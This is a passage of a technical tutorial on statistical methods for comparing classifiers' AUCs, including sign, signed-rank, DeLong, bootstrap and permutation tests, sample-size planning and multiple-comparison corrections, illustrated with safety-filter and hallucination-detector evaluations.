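The signed-rank test makes two assumptions that the sign test does not. It assumes symmetry, meaning that under the null hypothesis a lead of any given size is as likely for A as for B. It also assumes that differences can be compared across datasets well enough to rank them by size. Demšar calls this comparability qualitative, because a larger difference counts for more but its exact size does not matter.

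The ranking of the differences can depend on whether they are measured in AUC or in logits. In his data, tuning raised the AUC from 0.775 to 0.838 on a lymphography dataset and from 0.957 to 0.978 on a wine dataset. Across the 14 datasets, the lymphography gain is the largest in AUC, but the wine gain is the largest in logits. The signed-rank result hardly changes here, because both losses are small on either scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect the sign test, because the higher AUC always has the higher logit.

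The tests can also disagree because they test different hypotheses. Suppose A beats B by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.009 on nine datasets, and loses by 0.100 on the tenth. The sign test favours A ($p$ = 0.021). The signed-rank test also favours A, but not significantly ($p$ = 0.084). The mean difference is −0.0055, which favours B, with a t-test p-value of about 0.6. If the tenth dataset contains the attacks that a safety filter most needs to catch, the sign test's result would be a poor reason to choose A.

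### Demšar's recommendations and experiments

Demšar recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers over several datasets. He doubts that gaps on different datasets are comparable in size, as the t-test assumes. He also objects that averaging the gaps lets one excellent result make up for poor results elsewhere, when most users want a classifier that does well on as many problems as possible. He accepts the t-test when there are many datasets or good reason to expect normally distributed differences. The sign test makes the fewest assumptions, but he considers it too weak to be generally useful.

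In his approach, repeated runs or cross-validation serve only to give a reliable score for each dataset, which then counts as one observation.

He also advises against counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own dataset, a common practice in the conference papers he surveyed. He imagines one algorithm beating another on each of a thousand datasets, never by a significant margin. Any one of these wins could be luck, but together they are overwhelming evidence of a difference, which this practice would discard.

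Demšar tested the methods on real data, using seven learning algorithms and 40 datasets from a public repository. For each pair of algorithms, he drew 1,000 random samples of ten datasets, applied the tests to the classification accuracies in each sample, and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. He gave datasets that favoured one algorithm a higher chance of being drawn, to imitate a researcher who chooses problems that suit a new method.

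At one setting of this bias, Demšar gives results for all 21 pairs. On average across the pairs, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in 63% of draws, the t-test in 36% and the sign test in 31%. The signed-rank test rejected it most often for every pair. Demšar takes this as an indication that outliers or other violations of the t-test's assumptions are common in such comparisons.

These percentages only approximate power, because nobody knows which null hypotheses were false. The signed-rank p-values average about half the t-test's, but mixing one-tailed and two-tailed calculations would produce a similar ratio, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

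The experiments also show that a test's result can depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Demšar applied Bouckaert's measure of replicability to repeated draws of ten datasets. For a decision tree learner with and without tuning, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in 521 of 1,000 draws, so two researchers with different draws would agree only about half the time. The sign test had a replicability of 0.74 for the same pair, but only because it rarely rejected the null hypothesis (157 draws). Demšar advises using as many suitable datasets as possible.

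He later became more critical of significance tests in general. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, argues that machine learning researchers should abandon them. One reason it gives is that any gap becomes significant with enough data, as it does with enough runs. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) applies this objection to the signed-rank test, where a very small difference easily becomes significant when there are many datasets.

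As an alternative, Benavoli and colleagues calculate the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent, meaning that their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. They made 540 comparisons between pairs of classifiers, each on a single dataset, and 199 of the differences were significant under a corrected t-test. In 142 of these 199, the probability of a difference of more than one point was above 95%. They judged the classifiers practically equivalent in six and could not decide in the other 51. They also found practical equivalence in 74 of the 341 non-significant comparisons, a conclusion that a significance test cannot support.

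To do the same with AUC, an evaluator would have to decide how small a gap is negligible, which is worth doing whatever the test. But the objection about large samples matters little to an evaluator with six or eight safety datasets, who is far more likely to miss a real difference than to find a trivial one significant.

### Which observations can be counted

The sign test is best suited to datasets that differ too much for their gaps in AUC to be comparable. Suppose one dataset contains jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), another contains hallucinated medical claims, and a third contains transcripts with and without deception. A gap of 0.02 may be large on one of these and trivial on another, but "model A ranked the items better" means the same thing on all three. If the datasets are more alike, such as several collections of harmful prompts with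 similar labelling rules, the signed-rank test is the better choice because it has more power.

Both tests assume independent observations, but datasets often overlap because benchmark builders reuse prompts from earlier collections. In the extreme case, ten datasets might be five pairs of near-copies. A would then win on both members of a pair or on neither, so ten wins out of ten would be no stronger evidence than five out of five. The sign test would give a p-value of 0.002, when the correct value is 0.0625. It is safer to merge overlapping datasets or keep only one from each group.

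Runs on the same items cause a larger error if the evaluator wants conclusions about new items. In the notation used earlier, the difference in run $r$ is $g + e_r$ when the models are equally good on the population, so A wins the run if $e_r$ is greater than $-g$. Suppose item noise and run noise have the same symmetric distribution. Then $-g$ and the $n$ values of $e_r$ are $n+1$ independent draws from one distribution, and $-g$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. Each number of wins from 0 to $n$ therefore has probability $1/(n+1)$.

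With six runs, one model then wins all six about 29% of the time (2/7), compared with 3% under the sign test's null hypothesis. With twenty runs, one model wins at least 15 of them 57% of the time. The sign test on runs is valid for the narrower claim that A wins more than half of all runs on these particular items, but five runs are too few to support even that claim.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a sign test on individual items, but it compares the models' correct answers rather than their AUCs. The evaluator sets a threshold for each model, then counts the items that only A classifies correctly and the items that only B does, leaving out those that both get right or both get wrong. If A alone is right on 14 items and B alone on six, the two-sided p-value is about 0.12, the same as for 14 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin.

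McNemar's test does not establish whether two models' AUCs differ. Two models can rank the items identically, and so have the same AUC, yet differ significantly under the test because one has a badly placed threshold. They can also give the same yes/no answer on every item but have different AUCs, because they order the items differently within each side of the threshold.

McNemar's test is useful for deciding which of two deployed filters makes fewer mistakes. It needs only one pass over one test set, and Demšar notes that Dietterich found it about as powerful as the 5×2 cv test. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) extends this comparison of error rates to algorithms trained in cross-validation by combining the ten correlated tables of right and wrong answers into one.

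### The TabLens design

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, used the signed-rank test to check whether language models classify better than chance. In their benchmark, TabLens, the model sorts the rows of a table into two classes, such as patients with and without diabetes. They applied the test to five models on 24 established datasets, with no labelled examples in the prompt.

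For each model, Grushina and colleagues averaged the AUC over up to five runs on each dataset and subtracted 0.5. They then applied a one-sided signed-rank test to the 24 results, with a correction for testing five models. They used the repeated runs only to make each dataset's score more reliable, and did not count them as separate observations, which would have given up to 120 values per model. The test also doesn't require item-level scores, which they had not stored.

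This is a sound way to handle runs and datasets, but another step in the scoring undermines the test. Grushina and colleagues replace every AUC below 0.5 with 1 − AUC, reasoning that one could reverse the classifier's decisions. But someone without labelled examples would not know to reverse them. The replacement also prevents negative differences, so $R_-$ is zero. Unless some AUCs are exactly 0.5, the one-sided p-value for 24 datasets is then $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, even for a model that guesses at random.

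The averages are more informative. On a test set of 150 positive and 150 negative items, random scores would have an average AUC of about 0.53 after the replacement, and somewhat higher on smaller sets. The five models averaged about 0.61 to 0.73 across the 24 datasets, so they probably do beat chance. Grushina and colleagues need only rerun the signed-rank test with the original AUCs to test this properly.

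## Tests that use the individual items

An evaluator who keeps each item's score, not just each run's AUC, can test whether model A would rank new items of the same kind better than model B. One pass of each model is enough, although averaging several passes reduces run noise.

### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of a single AUC. If the true AUC is $\theta$, then

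$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_{+}-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_{-}-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random harmful items both score higher than one random harmless item, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random harmful item scores higher than two random harmless ones. If pairs that share an item were independent, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ would both equal $\theta^2$ and only the first term would remain. In practice both are larger, because a harmful item that outranks one harmless item probably has a high score and outranks most of the other harmless items.

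$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They suggest using the values for exponential distributions, $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. When the AUC is 0.80 or more, these values give slightly larger standard errors than the other shapes they tried.

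For an AUC of 0.90 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. The three terms of the numerator are 0.09, 0.81 and 4.22, and dividing their sum by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.023. Treating the 10,000 pairs as independent would leave only the first term and give 0.003, less than a seventh of the right value.

### The running example and new items

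Suppose that both models in the running example have AUCs close to 0.90 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The standard error of the gap between them also depends on $r$, the correlation between their AUCs over repeated draws of items:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If $r$ is 0.7, the standard error of the gap is about 0.0175. The observed gap of 0.0086 is 0.49 standard errors from zero ($p$ = 0.62), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.043. The t-test on the five runs gave $p$ = 0.041 for the same gap. The two results are compatible because A probably does better than B on these 200 items, but the data provide almost no evidence about which model would do better on another 200.

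The t-test on runs would also often mislead an evaluator about new items. Suppose the two models are equally good over all possible items. The average gap over five runs then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.0175^2 + 0.0029^2}$, or 0.0178. The t-test divides this gap by the run-to-run standard error of only 0.0029, so its $t$ values are about 6.1 times too large. The test calls a gap significant when $|t|$ exceeds 2.78, which is equivalent to a correctly scaled $|t|$ with 4 degrees of freedom exceeding only 0.45. The test would therefore declare one of two equal models better about 67% of the time.

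The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and it matters a good deal:

| Correlation between the two AUCs | Standard error of the gap | z for a gap of 0.0086 | False positives of the five-run t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0226 | 0.38 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.0175 | 0.49 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.0101 | 0.85 | 49% |

The gap would be significant for new items only if the correlation were above about 0.98. The other approximations matter less. The calculation assumes exponential scores and normally distributed noise, and it treats the run noise estimated from five runs as exact. The standard error of 0.0175 is also for scores from a single run, so it already includes some run noise. Removing that noise lowers the 67% to about 65%.

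Hanley and McNeil's original formula does not give the correlation between the two areas, but their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table for finding it from the correlation between the two sets of ratings. When the item scores are available, it is simpler to estimate everything, including the correlation, from them.

### DeLong's test

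The usual way to do so is the test from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It works without assuming a value for the correlation or a distribution for the scores. The table below applies it to the six items from the first section, with invented scores for a second model.

| Item | A's score | A's share of pairs won | B's score | B's share of pairs won | Difference in share |
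|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first step is to compute each item's share of pairs won. For a harmful item, this is the share of harmless items that score lower, and for a harmless item, it is the share of harmful items that score higher. A tie counts as half a win. The average share within either class is the model's AUC, which is 0.833 for A and 0.778 for B.

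The second step is to subtract B's share from A's for each item and compute the variance of these differences within each class. Here it is 0.065 in both. The last step is to divide the gap in AUC by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_A - \mathrm{AUC}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{+}^2}{n_{+}} + \dfrac{s_{-}^2}{n_{-}}}}$$

where $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are the two variances. The standard error is 0.21, so $z$ = 0.056/0.21 = 0.27. In a real evaluation with enough items, $z$ is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. Three items per class are far too few for that, so the example only shows the arithmetic.

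In *powerROC*, Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) write the same denominator as the variance of A's AUC plus the variance of B's, minus twice the covariance of the two AUCs. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do well or badly on the same items. Taking the difference item by item, as in the table, accounts for this covariance automatically. In the example, the estimated correlation between the two AUCs is 0.58.

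With several runs, the evaluator can average each item's share over the runs before taking the differences. The mean of these averaged shares is still the mean AUC over the runs. Averaging the scores instead would give the AUC of the combined runs, which may be higher than that of any single run.

Hossain and Sumi (2013), in *Comparing Two Diagnostic Processes*, simulated pairs of tests with equal AUCs between 0.60 and 0.90, a thousand times in each setting. DeLong's test rejected the null hypothesis in 4% to 7% of the simulations, with the highest rates in samples of 20 items per class. They also simulated pairs with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90. With 80 items per class, DeLong's test detected the difference 77% of the time when the two tests' scores had a correlation of 0.25, and 99% when the correlation was 0.75. With 20 items per class, those rates fell to 25% and 43%.

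DeLong's test compares areas, so it can miss a difference in the shape of the curves. Two models can have equal AUCs even if one catches more harmful prompts when false alarms must be rare and the other catches more when they can be common. Venkatraman and Begg, in *A distribution-free procedure for comparing receiver operating characteristic curves*, test whether the two curves are identical at every threshold. When Hossain and Sumi simulated curves that crossed but had equal areas, with 80 items per class, this test rejected its null hypothesis in 21% to 61% of cases, while DeLong's test rejected its own in about 5%. Both tests behaved correctly, since the curves differed but their areas did not. For a filter that has to run at a low false positive rate, though, an evaluator should compare the true positive rates at that point instead of relying on either test.

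A test on individual items and a test on matched configurations can give different results for the same base models. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two base models to predict dementia and tested every version on the same 853 people. The best version of Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.849 and the best version of Qwen2.5-7B had 0.839. DeLong's test on those 853 people gave $p$ = 0.235 for the difference. In a paired t-test over 252 matched configurations, Qwen2.5 was ahead by 0.0077 on average, with $p$ = 0.035.

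The t-test result is weaker than it looks because the 252 pairs come from only 36 pairs of trained models, each with seven ways of generating the output, and all share the same test set. The DeLong test does not correct for selection, although each of the two versions it compared was the best of 252 on the same people. Neither p-value is good evidence that one base model is better for new patients.

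### The paired bootstrap and the permutation test

The *paired bootstrap* replaces DeLong's formula with repeated sampling. The evaluator draws 100 harmful items with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the harmless items. Each drawn item keeps its scores from both models. The evaluator then computes the two AUCs and the gap between them, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 0.05 level.

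Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a common mistake, because models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. In the running example, each AUC has an interval of about ±0.044, so the intervals overlap unless the gap between the AUCs is larger than 0.089. In a test on the paired difference, a gap of only 0.034 is significant.

In the permutation test, the evaluator tosses a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two models' scores, then recomputes the gap. The p-value is the share of swap patterns that give a gap at least as large as the real one in either direction. If the scores are on different scales, such as token probabilities for one model and ratings from 0 to 10 for the other, the evaluator first replaces each model's scores with their ranks. The six items above have 64 possible swap patterns, and 56 of them give a gap of at least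 0.056 in either direction, so $p$ = 0.875.

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the models are interchangeable on every item, which is stronger than equal AUCs. The distinction made little difference in Hossain and Sumi's simulations, where a permutation test on the gap in AUC rejected the null hypothesis 4% to 7% of the time when the curves crossed but had equal areas. Its power was usually close to that of DeLong's test. Braun and Alonzo (2008), in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves*, avoid the problem of different scales in another way, by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels within each model instead of swapping scores between models.

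DeLong's test, the bootstrap and the permutation test usually agree closely when comparing two AUCs on a few hundred unrelated items, and DeLong's test is the quickest. The other two are easier to adapt when the items are related.

### Items that come in groups

As described so far, all three methods treat items of the same class as independent draws, but safety datasets often contain groups of related items, such as prompts from one template or turns from one conversation.

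If every group has $m$ items and the differences in share have a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For groups of ten items with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the true variance is 3.7 times the estimated one, so the true standard error is 1.9 times the estimated one. If both classes have this structure, a test at the 0.05 level gives false positives about 31% of the time.

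Resampling whole groups addresses this problem. In the bootstrap, the evaluator draws templates or conversations with replacement and keeps every item in each one drawn. In the permutation test, one coin toss decides whether to swap the models for an entire group. Some datasets pair each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, such as "how do I kill a process on my computer?" Each pair is also a group, even though its two prompts belong to different classes.

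The number of groups then limits how small the p-value can be. A hundred prompts from five templates give only 32 patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, as in a sign test with five observations. The bootstrap's failure is harder to notice, because with five groups it still produces an interval, though one that tends to be too narrow.

### Few items in one class

The size of the smaller class limits how precisely the AUC can be estimated. With ten harmful and ten harmless items and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.074. Adding 9,990 more harmless items reduces it only to 0.065. Small classes also produce high AUCs by chance. If the scores are random, ten items per class give AUCs between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of samples.

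Mittal and Mittal (2026) had this problem in *Does the Ranking Hold?* when they compared four hallucination detectors on two small language models. They gave each model 200 trivia questions and used each detector to separate the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B only five. A detector that scored answers at random would get almost the same range of AUCs with five right answers and 195 wrong ones as with ten of each. Moving one of the five right answers from one end of the ranking to the other would change the AUC by 0.2.

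| Detector | AUC on Llama (95% interval) | AUC on Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Contradictions between repeated answers | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Spread of meanings across repeated answers | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

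Mittal and Mittal report that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. With only four detectors, two random orderings would have a correlation at least this far from zero a third of the time. On Qwen, the best and worst detectors differ by 0.036, while every interval is at least 0.13 wide. The data are compatible with both a true reversal and the same ranking on both models.

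They also describe the word-overlap detector as statistically tied with the more expensive methods, because the intervals overlap. But a paired test can find a difference even when two separately computed intervals overlap, and with so few right answers, a non-significant result would not show that the detectors are equally good. They have released the scores for each item, so anyone can run the paired test.

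The intervals for Qwen may even be too narrow. A bootstrap can draw only 126 different combinations from five right answers, and on average it underestimates those answers' contribution to the variance by about a fifth.

More balanced classes would not have been enough on their own, because a confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the items but not for mistakes in labelling them. On a second set of questions, an automatic labeller marked about 60% of the answers as correct, and the intervals shrank to a width of about 0.16. But AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, and Mittal and Mittal concluded that the labels were wrong, because models of this size usually get less than 30% right.

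### AUCs close to 1

The skew of AUCs near 1 also makes the normal approximation less accurate. An AUC of 0.99 with 100 items per class has a standard error of 0.007, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.976 to 1.004, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. Computing the interval on the logit scale keeps it below 1 and gives 0.960 to 0.998.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint*, simulated comparisons of two models with equal AUCs of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With DeLong's normal approximation, the false positive rate was reasonably close to 5% in many settings, but less so with small samples and an AUC of 0.95. Their alternative, which reweights the pairs of items instead of assuming a symmetric distribution, was more reliable in those cases. Hossain and Sumi found rates between 4% and 7% for DeLong's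 test at an AUC of 0.90, even with 20 items per class, so the problem seems to be limited to higher AUCs or differently shaped distributions.

In the extreme case of perfect separation, every harmful item scores above every harmless one, so every bootstrap sample has an AUC of exactly 1 and the percentile interval is [1, 1]. DeLong's standard error is also zero. The model's true AUC can still be well below 1. Suppose a quarter of all harmful prompts are in a language the model handles poorly, and it scores these below every harmless prompt and the rest above. Its true AUC is 0.75, but a random sample of ten harmful prompts would contain none of the difficult ones about 6% of the time, and the evaluator would then get an AUC of 1 with an interval of zero width.

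Without assumptions about the scores, a model that perfectly separates ten items per class could still have a true AUC as low as about 0.69 at the usual 95% level. Reporting that limit or collecting harder items would be better than reporting a confidence interval of [1, 1].

### Models fitted to the same data

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* gives three conditions for DeLong's test: both models are trained and fixed before the test, the test items are drawn independently from the population, and the training data are separate from the test data. A language model that the evaluator prompts but does not train meets the first condition, unless the evaluator chose the prompt by trying several on the test items.

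Problems arise when an evaluator fits parameters to the items. Suppose a guard model gives each prompt a score, and the evaluator uses logistic regression to combine this score with the output of a probe. The original model is a special case of the combined model, with the probe's weight set to zero, so statisticians call the two models *nested*.

*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) simulated this situation with 500 patients and medical predictors. When the added predictor was worthless, DeLong's test at the 0.05 level rejected the null hypothesis in at most 0.6% of simulations. When the added predictor was moderately useful and unrelated to the existing one, the likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the predictor improves the fit of the regression, detected it about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for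 DeLong's test.

Vickers and colleagues computed the AUCs on the same patients they had used to fit the regressions, which breaks the condition of separate data. Nesting also causes a problem, because a predictor that adds no information gets a weight close to zero and the two models then order the items almost identically. The difference in AUC and its standard error shrink together, so their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. Seshan, Gonen and Begg found serious bias in both the test statistic and its estimated variance in *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models*.

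The usual advice is to test the added predictor in the regression, then report the change in AUC to describe how much it adds. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* uses a likelihood-ratio test first, then gives an approximate DeLong interval for the change. An evaluator with enough items can also fit the combination of predictors on one set and compare the AUCs on another.

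Cross-validation produces the opposite error, too many false positives. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a dataset, randomly scrambled the same proportion of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models had equal expected performance, but DeLong's test on the pooled test folds of a 10-fold cross-validation was significant 21% of the time, and 77% of the time when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. A paired t-test on the folds of the same dataset was significant 13% and 72% of the time, respectively.

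A model's chance advantage on a dataset recurs each time the evaluator splits the dataset again, as in Dietterich's simulations. Zeng and colleagues examined 210 studies in leading biomedical journals and found that 204 had used a test that ignores the dependence between folds.

### How many items a comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number per class is approximately

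$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2V(1-r)}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = Q_1 + Q_2 - 2\theta^2$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. At an AUC of 0.90, $V$ is 0.051. To separate 0.90 from 0.92 with a correlation of 0.7, an evaluator needs about 600 harmful and 600 harmless items. Allowing for the slightly smaller variance at 0.92 lowers this to about 550.

| Correlation between the two AUCs | Items per class to separate 0.90 from 0.92 |
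|---|---|
| 0 (separate items for each model) | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 200 |

The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true gap. If the true gap in the running example were 0.0086, the evaluator would need about 3,200 items per class, assuming a correlation of 0.7. With the example's 100 items per class, the test would find a significant difference only about one time in five, even if the true gap were 0.02.

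Grolleau and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a study should include at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases. With that many cases, the 95% interval for a single AUC of 0.90 is about 0.09 wide, which is within the maximum of 0.1 they recommend, but separating two good models takes far more cases.

Their web tool estimates the required number by simulation, so it does not depend on the approximations above. If the evaluator has a pilot set with scores from both models, the tool draws many larger samples from it with replacement, runs DeLong's test on each, and counts how often the result is significant. Without a pilot set, the evaluator describes the expected distribution of scores. In one example with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.78 and highly correlated scores, the estimate was 770 patients, including 154 positive cases.

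The pilot method treats the gap in the pilot data as the true gap. If an evaluator decided to run a larger comparison because a small pilot looked promising, the pilot gap is probably larger than the true one, and the recommended number of items will be too small. Planning for the smallest gap that would matter in practice is safer.

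## Many models, many tests: correcting for multiple comparisons

Most safety evaluations compare more than two models, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of models. With $k$ models there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 models make 10 pairs and 15 models make 105.

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 models as deception detectors. In its method, a language model splits the facts behind a task into single statements and scores how far a response omits, distorts, evades or obscures each one. All 15 models scored the same 600 responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written and two experts had labelled. The AUCs, each reported with a ± value, run from 0.875 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.974 ± 0.002 for Claude Opus 4.6.

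Two models' ± ranges can fail to overlap without showing that the models differ, because the ranges almost certainly measure only run noise. Cai and colleagues label the ± values as standard deviations but do not state how many repetitions they used or what varied between them. The values are far too small to include item noise. About 284 of the responses are deceptive and 316 honest, so Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.011 for GPT-4o's AUC of 0.935, compared with ±0.001 in the table. Some of the values may be too small even for run noise. An appendix gives Qwen3-235B an AUC of 0.920 for what appears to be the same setup, which is seven of its standard deviations below the 0.927 in the main table.

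### How false positives accumulate

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, $m$ tests at the 0.05 level have a family-wise error rate of $1-0.95^m$. This is 26% for six tests and over 99% for 105.

Comparisons between pairs of models are not independent, because each model appears in several pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. With 15 equally good models, the chance of at least one significant comparison is about 82% if every pair of models is equally correlated.

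The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 comparisons, ten of which involve a real difference, and each test has 80% power. On average, eight real differences and 4.5 false positives will be significant at the 0.05 level, so more than a third of the significant results will be false. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% would limit that share to about one in 20. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% is stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false positive.

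### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 18 tests, a result is significant at the 5% level only if its p-value is at most 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%. The limit holds however the tests depend on each other, because that probability cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate false positive probabilities.

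Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the earlier results are significant. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses to have a p-value at or below $0.05/m_0$, which happens at most 5% of the time.

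The **Benjamini–Hochberg** procedure controls the false discovery rate. The evaluator sorts the p-values in the same way, but compares the one at rank $i$ with $0.05\,i/m$. The evaluator then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its threshold and counts every result up to that rank as significant, including any with p-values above their own thresholds.

The difference between the three is easy to see in *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026), which tests a way to detect hallucinations with little computation. The score measures how strongly a model's probabilities concentrate on one option for the first word of its answer. Gabriel and Wang compared its AUC with those of three methods that sample ten more answers and measure how well they agree in full wording, in meaning, or in the first word only. With three models and two question sets, this made 18 paired bootstrap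 tests.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | below 0.001 | 0.0028 | 0.0028–0.0045 | 0.0028–0.0222 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0028 | 0.0056 | 0.0278 |
| 11 | 0.014 | 0.0028 | 0.0063 | 0.0306 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.0028 | 0.0071 | 0.0333 |
| 13 | 0.025 | 0.0028 | 0.0083 | 0.0361 |
| 14 | 0.082 | 0.0028 | 0.0100 | 0.0389 |
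| 15–18 | 0.105–0.416 | 0.0028 | 0.0125–0.0500 | 0.0417–0.0500 |

Thirteen of the p-values are below 0.05. The same nine remain significant under both Bonferroni and Holm, which stops at 0.008. All 13 remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. But these p-values are one-sided. If the evaluator doubles them to allow for a difference in either direction, 12 are below 0.05, nine remain significant under Holm and 11 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

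The tests are also dependent, because they share questions and all involve the first-word score. Holm and Bonferroni are valid under any dependence, but the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version for arbitrary dependence divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 3.5 for $m = 18$ tests. With the original one-sided p-values, nine results remain significant under this version.

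Correction matters most when comparing the first-word score with agreement in meaning, the strongest competing method on average. Without correction, the first-word score was significantly better in three of the six settings, but only one of those differences remains significant after Holm correction over all 18 tests. Gabriel and Wang had already described the two methods as matching, which is fair with or without correction.

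### Which tests belong together

If the evaluator applied the Holm correction only to the six tests against agreement in meaning, two would remain significant instead of one. The result depends on which tests count as one family, so the evaluator should define the family before seeing any p-values.

Correcting over only the most promising comparisons counts too few tests. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects over all 28 pairs of its eight systems, so the number of tests does not depend on which systems score highest. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, also corrects over every comparison performed, including unreported ones. In its example with nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction over all 36 pairs.

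All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. An adjusted p-value already includes the correction, so readers can compare it directly with 0.05. For Holm's method, the evaluator multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. Several comparisons can therefore have the same adjusted value even if their original p-values differed.

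A smaller problem is that using too few bootstrap samples can make it impossible for any result to pass the corrected threshold. With 1,000 samples, as Gabriel and Wang used, the smallest p-value an evaluator can report is about 0.001. The Bonferroni threshold for the 105 pairs of 15 models is 0.00048, which requires more than 2,000 samples to reach.

### What correction costs

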